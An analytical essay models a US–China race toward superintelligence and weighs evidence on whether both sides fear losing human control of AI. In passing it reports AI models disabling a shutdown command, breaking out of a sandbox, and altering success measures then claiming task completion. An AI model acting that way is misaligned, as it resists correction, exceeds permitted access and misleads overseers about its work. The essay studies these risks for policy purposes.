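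For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win under their formulas. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so, and above 8.9, each pauses regardless. On their scale, where a safe win counts as 1 and a safe defeat as 0, the illustration's loss of 90 corresponds to a C of 4, which falls in the range where trust matters, as in the simpler model. If the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, the thresholds can fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, and a C of 4 is then enough for both to pause without trust.

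States in the model can reach that point because one that "pauses" stays in the race but proceeds more slowly and safely. In the first of these cases, it still has about an 18% chance of winning against an equal rival that races. Its staying in the race gives the world some chance of a safe winner. This is an odd way to model a moratorium but a reasonable way to model a red line against losing oversight, since a state that respected such a line could continue AI-assisted research.

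Roussel and colleagues also find that the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 80% of the time on equal terms, it pauses alongside its rival once C is above about 0.04, while the laggard does so only once C is above about 3.1. The leader can be careful and still probably win, whereas the laggard may have to cut corners to have a chance. This finding runs against the common view that the leader has the least reason to stop. It holds only if the lead survives the pause, and a leader that feared theft or a sudden breakthrough elsewhere might feel less secure.

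The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check its formulas, but its choice of inputs deserves some caution. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that it is a separate question whether the conditions for a pause are met today.

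### "Better dead than Red"

One of two ways a state in the illustration could come to accept the double-digit risk that Hendrycks and colleagues associate with the slogan "Better dead than Red" is by valuing the prize more. It would race alone at a 20% risk of losing control only if W, the value of the prize, was above 22.5, a quarter of the harm from losing control.

The slogan describes the other way, which is to dread defeat as much as death. Suppose S rises from 10 to 90, the same as L. Racing alone is still worth −10, because S matters only if the rival races. But if the rival does race, holding is now worth −90 and racing −50, and no increase in the risk of losing control could make holding the better choice. The state would also hold only if it put the chance of the rival racing below 20%, compared with 56% before. Someone who would rather be dead than Red therefore has a reason to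 race only if the other side is already racing or he expects it to.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state develops superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. The United States is about to develop superintelligence, with a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop it instead. It considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, so it goes ahead because 10% is the smaller risk. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision, even if American officials feared defeat as much as before.

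A more fatalistic essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that because the danger is shared while only the winner gets the prize, "the rational move is to ignore the risk". No company would sell a product with a 50% chance of exploding, the essay says, but states would accept such odds when the prize is the world. This goes too far, because a state can disregard only the part of the risk that its own choice does not affect. In the illustration, a 50% risk makes racing alone worth −40, which would be irrational to ignore. The essay is right, though, that states that already expect a race may continue it even at very bad odds.

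There is some precedent for leaders running such risks. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites John F. Kennedy's estimate, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, that the chance of escalation to nuclear war was between one in three and even. But Kennedy was already in a confrontation, where backing down also had downsides, so his estimate is better evidence that leaders will stay in a dangerous contest than that they would start one.

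Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic test reflects the opposite attitude. Katzke and Futerman quote his remark that it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. A lone racer's threshold would be as low as Compton's only if L were about 333,000 times W, compared with nine times W in the illustration. Compton and an official who would accept a 10% risk could therefore agree about the physics or engineering and still disagree greatly about how much worse extinction is than losing.

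Compton's limit is an admirable standard, but it is weak evidence of how states behave under pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the scientists raised the question after Germany's defeat, when they no longer had to fear a Nazi bomb. The scientists also calculated that the risk was below the limit, so nobody had to give up the test to respect it.

### The assumptions that matter most

Whether the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game depends on p and on the ratio of L to W. Expert surveys cannot settle which of the two games states are playing. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, and they chose 15% to cover a wider range of catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control. The threshold in the illustration lies between these two figures. But the threshold should also change with the definition of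 disaster. Extinction is worse than most of the other catastrophes, so a narrower definition raises L as it lowers p.

W also depends on what a state gives up by holding, which is less under a narrow red line than under a ban on advanced AI. With W at 2 instead of 10, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 2%. But a state may benefit from faster research long before anyone reaches superintelligence. Abraham, Kavner and Moon include these interim gains in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, but the illustration leaves them out.

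Restraint is harder to sustain with more states. If four rivals each had an independent 20% chance of racing, the chance that at least one would race would be 59%, just above the 56% at which a state in the illustration stops holding back. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines what happens to everyone.

The illustration also assumes that each state chooses only once whether to race, whereas real governments can watch each other and change their minds. This could make restraint safer, since a state that holds back today can still respond if its rival starts racing, provided it notices in time. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, pausing would make sense until further safety work brought less benefit than getting ahead of the rival. An agreement might therefore weaken as both sides grew more confident in their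 safeguards.

Finally, the model assumes that each state weighs costs and benefits as a single person would. A president who faces an election within four years may care more about an early lead than about a disaster that might come later, and company executives may count only their own share of the harm. If such people make the decision, W will look larger and L smaller than they are for the country as a whole. The government may then act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma even though the country's payoffs are those of an assurance game.

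## What Washington and Beijing say about controlling advanced AI

Governments that doubt they could lose control of AI have little reason to share a red line against losing it, however real the danger is. It is hard to know what Washington and Beijing believe about this risk, because outsiders have to infer it from speeches, official documents, party journals, leaks and company statements.

A government has a reason to draw its red line at automated AI research only if it believes that this is where people would lose control of AI. People reading this evidence often confuse that belief with two broader ones, that AI is dangerous and that it could become uncontrollable. A government that worries only about hackers, who could use AI to shut down hospitals, will want better cyber defenses, and one that worries about uncontrollable AI in general may be satisfied with a reliable off switch.

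Leaders' speeches carry the most authority but are often vague and made for effect. Regulators write more precisely but have less power to commit the state. Officials may be franker in private, but their words usually reach the public through someone with an interest in the matter. Company leaders know the technology best but have the most money at stake. Actions and admissions against self-interest are generally better evidence than any of these.

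### Three meanings of "human control"

Xi Jinping said at a conference in July 2026, "We should ensure that AI is always under human control" (Mint, 2026). He could have meant control over weapons, society or AI itself.

In November 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover AI research, so a state could honor it even if its laboratories no longer understood their newest models.

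Control over society means a government can keep AI from weakening its authority. Beijing makes developers censor their chatbots so that the answers echo the Communist Party's positions and do not disturb social stability.

The loss-of-control argument is about control over AI itself. Developers need some of that control to make a chatbot obey the censors, but a chatbot that gives only approved answers about politics could still resist a shutdown. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Chinese company that tests AI for safety, reported on a lightweight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers warned the model of a shutdown without clearly telling it how to respond, it sometimes disabled the shutdown command and kept working, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Fangcun also found the model clearly safer than DeepSeek's earlier ones.

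Xi probably meant control over AI itself, at least in part. Kyle Chan, a China expert at the Brookings Institution, told the L.A. Times that Xi named the technological loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech that month. But the measures Xi asked for, such as "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", would apply to deepfakes and cyberattacks as well as to an AI system that nobody could stop. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", an indirect criticism of American limits on chip exports.

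The party's leading theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, took up a similar theme in the same month with *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a human tool") (Wen, 2026). The principle that technology should serve people leaves open how much they have to understand it. A laboratory whose staff approved new models without understanding them could still claim to be using AI as a tool.

### What the Geneva talks revealed

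American officials arrived in Geneva in 2024 with high hopes for the first talks on AI risk between the US and Chinese governments. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, offers two explanations. One is that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The other is that they were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence will transform the world, and so found misalignment and loss of control rather abstract. Chinese officials may privately share American fears about these dangers if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

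The episode cannot settle which explanation is right. Suppose the delegation had a 90% chance of dismissing the danger if it didn't believe in it, and a 60% chance if it did believe in it but suspected a trap. An observer who started at even odds should then put the chance of disbelief at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or only 60%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a dismissal during negotiations is weak evidence. The evidence is also old, since the talks took place two years before AI systems broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and into Hugging Face.

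Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the talks, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in AGI or as unaware of its risks as it claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely and that the heads of their leading laboratories complain openly about lacking computing power. He thinks China is behind out of necessity rather than choice. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, says some Americans suspect that China's emphasis on applications hides an AGI program "in the mountains somewhere".

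Most insiders think Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects its real aims, according to the same newspaper. Company valuations fit that view, as OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion in the spring of 2026, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. However, a government may lack an AGI program because it doubts AGI, fears AGI or cannot afford the program, so even a reliable account of China's spending would be weak evidence of its beliefs about control.

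### Chinese official documents and the party press

Chinese officials have long acknowledged that AI is dangerous. Beijing's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued that October, refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" while stressing self-reliance and practical applications, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Both statements refer to AI's dangers only in general terms.

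China's cyberspace regulator went much further in the 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It wrote that AI might one day make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself and develop self-awareness, and that such an AI could seek power and compete with humanity for control. This warning is clearly about AI itself, and American pressure would not explain why the regulator put it in a document for Chinese companies and officials.

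The passage falls well short of a warning about automated research. The regulator foresaw leaps in intelligence, which is how an intelligence explosion would look from outside, but did not attribute them to AI systems that design their successors. It also mentioned self-awareness, though an AI system could escape human control without it. The September 2026 edition is less speculative. According to Mint, it describes AI as increasingly able to do tasks on people's behalf, act in the physical world and deceive. Deception matters for oversight because people cannot correct a system that misleads them about what it is doing. However, listing this risk does not necessarily mean the regulator treats it as urgent.

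The party press became more direct after the Hugging Face breach. On July 24, 2026, *Qiushi*'s website carried Zhong Yan's commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI runs out of control?"). Zhong (2026) accepts OpenAI's account that its models meant no harm and were only trying to finish their test, but finds this worrying. Zhong argues that even if everything an AI system says is safe, it can combine hundreds or thousands of small actions into a route its designers never imagined. The commentary cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, as well as the objection of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behavior onto machines. Zhong sides with the growing number who consider the risk "real".

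Zhong then blames the American approach of leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. The commentary is obviously useful as propaganda, but its argument about small actions applies equally to a Chinese AI agent, and Zhong asks leading companies everywhere to be cautious. It is therefore fair evidence that the party lets its readers hear that AI may become uncontrollable. It is weaker evidence about automated research, because the models in the example were taking a hacking test.

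In February, the party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), had printed a stronger case for caution in an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said that training AI on human feedback, the usual way to instill human values, will probably fail with superintelligence. He said it would be better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush humanity into a disaster from which it could not recover. He thought one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone requires international cooperation. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. Beijing allowed these views to be published, but Zeng was speaking as a scientist, so the interview does not show that the government has adopted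 them.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the regulator's magazine on September 13, 2026. It attracted attention abroad partly because Chen runs the country's main intelligence agency. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* and Jinrongjie's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) both set out the six risks he lists:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors and threaten China's political system and ideology.
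2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and describes a new stage in which AI fights AI.
3. Foreign spies can use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI products.
4. Countries with an advantage in AI use export controls and closed technology to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, corrupted data and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law cannot keep up.
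6. AI is transforming war in favor of whoever can see, judge and strike more precisely.

None of the six is AI escaping human control. The fifth comes closest, because an algorithm is hard to correct when people cannot see how it works, but Chen treats this mainly as a problem for law and public order. His remedies include better monitoring and early warnings, as well as more research on chips and the basic principles of AI. In David Cowhig's translation (2026), he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

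American journalists read the article differently. The L.A. Times reported that China's spy chief had warned that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control. *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report in the Business Times, concluded that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. The Chinese text supports Bloomberg's reading, because Chen's list describes the danger to the party as coming from enemies who use AI against it.

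One American official told the L.A. Times that the article accurately reflects private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks. This claim would be important if the official knew of private conversations that go beyond the article, but the newspaper does not name the official or give the claim's basis. The administration was then arguing over whether to negotiate with China, so the remark could have served one side of that argument.

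Chan and Remler interpret such signs differently. Chan thinks China is increasingly worried about losing control of AI and is watching American accidents very closely. He has noticed the subject more often in official speeches and documents. Remler accepts that the party would not tolerate an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule, but calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees an international problem that requires negotiation. Both could be right, since Beijing could take the danger seriously and still prefer to deal with it alone.

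Chen does not mention uncontrollable AI, but his colleagues may still worry about it. A minister responsible for catching spies is likely to write about foreign threats, just as the cyberspace regulator is likely to write about technical ones. The regulator's framework is therefore the better source on what Chinese officials believe about control. Chen's article gives better evidence of how that worry ranks among their other concerns.

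### Trump and his administration

Donald Trump's public statements on AI have moved between confidence and caution. In July 2025 he said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it" (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025). In September 2026 he called growing fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

He sounded more careful in November. He told CBS News that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position". On November 19 he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, speaking of AI, that "we have to watch it", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

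These cautions deserve some weight because they are in tension with his case for going faster. But they don't deserve much, since a few careful words at a summit are easy to offer and he did not specify what the bad elements were. They could be terrorists who use AI to build a bioweapon, or an AI system that nobody can stop.

Trump also tends to treat control as a matter of who gives the orders. He said that China has no guardrails except that "whatever President Xi says goes". A leader's authority over a laboratory is useful if the laboratory can control its AI systems, but otherwise the staff may be unable to carry out a shutdown order.

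Others in the administration changed their minds in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically. Sullivan, who had found Trump's team uninterested in AI talks with China, said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Some officials came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems. However, they mainly feared that people could use such AI to attack banks, hospitals and government databases. A government can believe AI is dangerous in this way without expecting to lose control of its own models.

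Officials also remained divided on whether to negotiate with China. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that spring that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

Some people in and around Congress argue more clearly that AI may become uncontrollable. At a House committee hearing in June 2025, Beall (2025) testified that the United States was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial advantage and an unprecedented one toward superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that advised Sanders, calls recursive self-improvement "the most likely candidate for the point of no return". Sanders and his allies do not speak for the administration, but they do connect automated research with loss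 of control.

The table sets out what the main official statements on each side express.

| Who | AI is dangerous | AI may become uncontrollable | Automated research is where this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Yes | Yes, by Chan's account of his July speech | Not in his reported remarks |
| China's cyberspace regulator | Yes | Yes, as a future possibility | Only hinted at, in the warning of sudden leaps |
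| Chen Yixin | Yes | Not among his six risks | Not among his six risks |
| Donald Trump | Yes at times, though he has also called the fears a hoax | Not clearly | Not in his reported remarks |
| US officials alarmed by Mythos | Yes, mainly because of cyberattacks | Unclear | Unclear |

Publicly, Chinese officials have gone further than Trump toward saying that AI could become uncontrollable. This does not necessarily mean that Beijing is more worried, because China routinely publishes official lists of risks, whereas Trump's views reach the public through speeches, interviews and social media posts.

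### American and Chinese laboratories

The heads of leading American companies go further than either government. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI systems were getting better at building their successors and, if unrestrained, could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. On September 22 OpenAI warned that people might become unable to supervise research they no longer understood, and said nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it could be done safely. Zhang (2026) reported both warnings to Chinese readers in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how can humans keep hold of the steering wheel?").

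In November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, also warned that people could lose control over unconstrained AI self-improvement and called for the industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

American experts are less united than these warnings suggest. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the dispute. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of research and that each gain in capability will speed up research less than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each step of progress takes more resources than the one before. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from useless to superhuman. The dispute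 is mainly about timing, and even if Naam is right that an intelligence explosion is not imminent, it could still be dangerous when it came.

Chinese writers have often described the pursuit of superintelligence as an American obsession. In *China’s AI Strategy*, Di compares it to a quest for divine enlightenment and contrasts it with China's search for practical applications. This contrast no longer fits Chinese companies well. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba has publicly embraced the goal, and South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) describes Chinese developers who hope self-improving AI will help them catch up.

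Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing company Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the company would focus on self-improving AI for the next two years, in an effort he named the "Touch High Project". He promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research to better understand how AI makes decisions. If Z.AI spends that money, it will be better evidence of concern than any speech, because the money could otherwise have gone toward catching up with competitors.

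Other Chinese researchers argue for self-improving AI on the grounds that development costs are soaring. Their September 2026 paper on "the last AI built by humans", described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, grades systems from level 1, where people do most of the development, to level 5, where AI improves its own method of improvement. The paper accepts that people may have to supervise the process to make sure that each round brings a real gain. A laboratory that kept people involved only for this reason would remove them once they cost more than they saved.

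Some engineers at China's top laboratories told reporters that an existential threat seemed distant because they trail the Americans by months or more. Zilan Qian, then at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks this view comes partly from a lack of experience, since people at the frontier may see more dangerous behavior from their models. She adds that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of studying AI's effects on society. If she is right about experience, their views could change quickly as their models improve.

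Chinese laboratories also say less than they know. Chan thinks they are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation, which is already weak abroad. In October a group of investigators reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some unintended browsing but found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. But Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, said that DeepSeek now puts much more effort into safety than it announces. A foreign government that judged Chinese developers by their public statements could therefore underestimate both the dangers they have seen and the care they take.

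Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University whom Zhang interviewed, considers AI a tool and thinks talk of an AI doomsday is exaggerated. But in his experiments on self-improvement, AI systems sometimes changed the measure of success and then reported that they had completed the task. He also ran into the familiar problem of code and reports too long for people to review. His team is now working on what it calls safe recursive self-improvement. Ma has seen a small version of the problem that worries the American companies, and he thinks engineers can solve it.

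### The gap between laboratories and officials

Amodei warns about China as well as about losing control of AI. He wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and he wants Washington to keep restricting chip exports. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that week that "you cannot do safety from second place". Trump agrees that the United States must stay ahead, and US officials have largely accepted the laboratories' argument for American dominance. But Trump has openly mocked the laboratories' fears of what they are building.

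In Beijing, American warnings about AI look like a maneuver. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026) reports that the nationalist newspaper Global Times saw a "hidden agenda" against Chinese AI in Amodei's proposal. China's foreign ministry called American appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering".

Some Chinese technology writers suspect a commercial motive instead. An essay in Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) argues that only the largest companies can afford the safety audits they recommend, so the audits would keep out competitors. It also describes the claim that the world needs more powerful AI to defend itself against dangerous AI as circular and convenient for those companies. It casts equal suspicion on the chipmaker Nvidia, which dismisses the warnings and profits when companies buy more chips. These are good reasons to check the companies' claims, but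 a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

Another Chinese essay, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), from the Economic Observer's opinion section, treats the danger as real and divides self-improving AI into five levels. Under its proposal, AI that does most of the research would need a special license and continuous audits. Unsupervised development of fully self-improving AI would be banned in principle, with experiments allowed only under the strictest security and a joint international assessment. People would have to approve every major change, and no single AI system could do all three of the following: propose a change, carry it out and judge the result. The proposal has no official standing, but it is very close to a red line against losing human oversight.

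## What happens to a shared red line when beliefs about control differ

Governments can study the same AI systems and still disagree about whether people will keep control of them. Roussel and colleagues caution that studies of the probability of catastrophe "face significant model uncertainty", so one government could honestly put the risk of an automated project at 5% and another at 20%. In the earlier model, two states are in a prisoner's dilemma if both put the risk at 5% and in an assurance game if both put it at 20%, but they are in neither game if one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%.

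### Three pairings of beliefs

In that model, both sides lose 90 if either loses control of a system. If one side dominates, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. Mutual restraint is worth 0. A state that puts the risk of losing control at p values racing alone at 10 − 100p, which is better than mutual restraint only if p is below 10%.

| Estimates of the risk | If the other side holds back | The red line this can support |
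|---|---|---|
| Both 20% | Neither wants to race | A line that each keeps for its own safety, if each knows the other is afraid too |
| One 5%, one 20% | Only the less worried state wants to race | A line that one keeps willingly and the other only for a reward or under threat |
| Both 5% | Both want to race | A bargain that lasts while each can catch and punish cheating |

Two states can fail to keep a shared red line even when both fear losing control of AI. Suppose both put the risk at 20%, but each wrongly thinks the other puts it at 5%. Each then expects the other to race regardless, and given that expectation, it loses less by racing too (18) than by holding back (26). Both therefore cross the line, although they would have preferred to keep it. Tan describes a state in this position as reasoning that even a low chance of controlling AI is better than the zero chance left to whoever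 comes second.

If two states both trust their ability to control AI, each mainly fears the other's dominance. Both would still be better off if neither raced, since each loses 4.5 if both do. They could therefore agree on a limit, much as Washington and Moscow did on missile defenses. But each would gain 5 by secretly breaking the agreement.

A state may also be unworried because it doesn't expect superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state unaware of the military advantage would have no motive to race for it. Such a state could easily accept a red line, because it would be giving up something it didn't want. Its promise would be much less reliable if it later changed its mind about what AI could do.

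### A threat the other side does not expect

When only one state is worried, this can lead to an attack that neither side wanted. Suppose state A puts the risk of losing control at 5% and state B puts it at 20%. If A races alone, B expects to lose 26, with 18 from lost control and 8 from A's dominance. A doesn't know B's estimate, so it uses its own 5% to calculate B's expected loss as 14, with 4.5 from lost control and 9.5 from dominance.

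Suppose B could certainly stop A's project but would lose 20 by doing so, mostly from A's retaliation. B will act, because it expects to lose 26 if the project continues. A thinks B expects to lose only 14, so it doesn't expect B to act. A therefore goes ahead and B attacks. Deterrence fails because A underestimated how frightened B was, even though B was able to carry out its threat and intended to.

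If B puts the risk at p, it expects to lose 10 + 80p, so it will accept a loss of 20 to stop A when p is above 12.5%. A can therefore avoid the attack without adopting B's view of the technology, as long as it recognizes that B's estimate may be that high. If A would gain 5 from racing undisturbed and lose 10 if B disabled its project, it should hold back once it sees more than a one-in-three chance that B's estimate is above 12.5%.

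Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks Washington could make A's mistake, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. He suggests China could show it is serious by starting with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse. That would show that B was willing to take risks, but not why, and A could treat the sabotage as a bid for the lead.

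A can also overestimate how worried B is. If B's estimate was 5% but A believed B's estimate was 20%, A would give in to a threat that B would never have carried out. States therefore have a reason to sound more worried than they are.

### Why stating one's fear may not help

If B tells A how worried it is, A has reason to doubt it, because B would benefit from A's restraint whether or not it was worried, especially if B was behind and needed time to catch up. The leading state has an incentive to play down the danger, because that gives its rivals less reason to interfere and its own public less reason to demand limits.

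Suppose A initially thinks there is a 25% chance that B is truly frightened. B would always issue a warning if frightened, and would issue the same warning 80% of the time if unworried. Hearing the warning should raise A's estimate only to about 29% (0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8)), still below the one-in-three chance that would make A hold back.

The state that is behind may also play down the danger, because a limit could bind it too and keep it in second place. That would fit Jake Sullivan's remark to the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see such limits as a trap. American officials, in turn, suspect that Beijing pleads weakness to win concessions. The newspaper reports that Washington now believes its agreement on China's entry into the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage.

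Warnings are more believable when they go against the interests of whoever gives them, as when a leader in AI admits that its own projects could escape control. Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace came close to such a warning, but he also wanted to keep restricting China's chips. Beijing was suspicious of his essay, and in Washington, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Each side treated slowing down as a favor to the other. Amodei leads a company, but a government official who made the same proposal would probably meet similar suspicion.

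Many in Beijing also feel they have slowed down enough. Selina Xu, who leads research on China and AI policy in Eric Schmidt's office, has heard Chinese policymakers say that the Americans are "already" holding them back, according to Prensa Libre's *Xi Jinping y Donald Trump buscan una IA segura*. There is good evidence that they are. In November the United States extended its chip controls to certain overseas datacenters that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) adds that if Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, lost all access to overseas computing, its major releases could drop from one every six months to less than one a year.

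These controls make it harder to learn what Beijing believes, because a state that lacks the chips to race cannot show that it would choose not to. Americans who mainly fear Chinese dominance may accept this drawback. It is a problem for anyone who wants a shared red line, because Washington cannot tell whether a slower China is also more cautious.

### Restraint as a signal

A state that fears losing control of AI could prove its fear by doing something that an unworried state would not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines several kinds of costly signals, but its analysis needs some adapting because it asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

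A sunk cost is one that a state bears no matter what it does later. Patell and Guest find that sunk costs cannot reassure a rival, because an aggressive state would accept them too, wait until it was dominant and then exploit its position. Spending on safety research is a weak sign that a company fears catastrophe for a similar reason. The research also makes products more reliable, so a company without that fear might spend the same amount.

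Restraint at home is a better signal because a frightened state gives up less by it than a confident one does. If the rival is holding back, a state at 20% loses nothing by declining to race, since racing alone is worth −10 to it, while a state at 5% gives up 5. Once the rival is racing, the frightened state loses 8 by restraint and the confident one 9.5. Both losses are then large, and observers can learn little from the small difference about which kind of state is holding back. A government that wants to show its concern this way should do so before a race is under way.

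The rival also has to be able to see the restraint and notice if it ends. Otherwise a confident state could pretend to hold back until its rival relaxed. One remedy is a law requiring human oversight of AI research, so that a leader would lose political support for reversing course. Patell and Guest call this tying hands, and they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. It may work better against loss of control, because a president who abandoned such a law would endanger the voters themselves. It would help less in China, where leaders do not face competitive elections.

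Patell and Guest also suggest that a state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, as a kind of deposit. It would use the chips remotely and forfeit them if it broke its promise. A state that feared unsupervised research would not mind this condition, since it would not plan to cross the red line. The scheme is speculative, and the American rule on overseas datacenters would make a Chinese version harder to arrange.

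China's proposed export controls are an ambiguous signal. They would restrict foreign transfers of 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some of the most advanced models. The Commerce Ministry said one aim was to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The controls could hurt Chinese companies that want customers abroad, but a government that cared only about keeping its technology from competitors might also accept that harm. The controls also would not stop a Chinese laboratory from automating its research at home.

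### Joint research and incident reports

Evidence about AI itself may help more than evidence about a government's sincerity. American and Chinese scientists could agree to test whether a containment method holds against a model that they have told to escape. They could also say beforehand which result would change their minds. Neither government would then have to rely on the other's word. Chinese and Western researchers have already written recommendations on automated research together, so small-scale collaboration is possible. But each side would be tempted to propose tests that it knew its own systems would pass, and research on controlling AI can also help build it.

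Governments could also share what they learn from accidents. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which calls them "SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council's, which calls them "AI incidents". Neither term makes clear whether a laboratory would have to report that its staff no longer understood their research. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

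Shared incident data can support a red line even if the two states still disagree about the risk. Suppose both agree that the risk of losing control is 40% if advanced AI is hard to control and zero if it is easy. A's estimate of 5% then implies a one-in-eight chance that control is hard, and B's 20% implies a one-in-two chance. Both states then learn of an accident that is four times as likely if control is hard. A's estimate rises to about 15% and B's to 32%. The gap between them has grown slightly, but A is now above the 10% at which racing alone stops being worthwhile.

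However, a state that reports its own accident may give a frightened rival more reason to attack. In the example, B's expected loss from A's project rises from 26 to about 36. A might therefore hide the accident, or report only what the public already knows. Both sides would probably report more if they promised not to treat a report as grounds for an attack. But B would find that promise hard to keep if A reported a system that was still loose.

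### One line for different reasons

Rivals may not need to agree on how likely a loss of control is. Delaney observes that a takeover by an uncontrolled American system would be no better for China than American dominance. Beijing could therefore want a red line against automated AI research because it feared American dominance, while Washington accepted the same line because it feared losing control.

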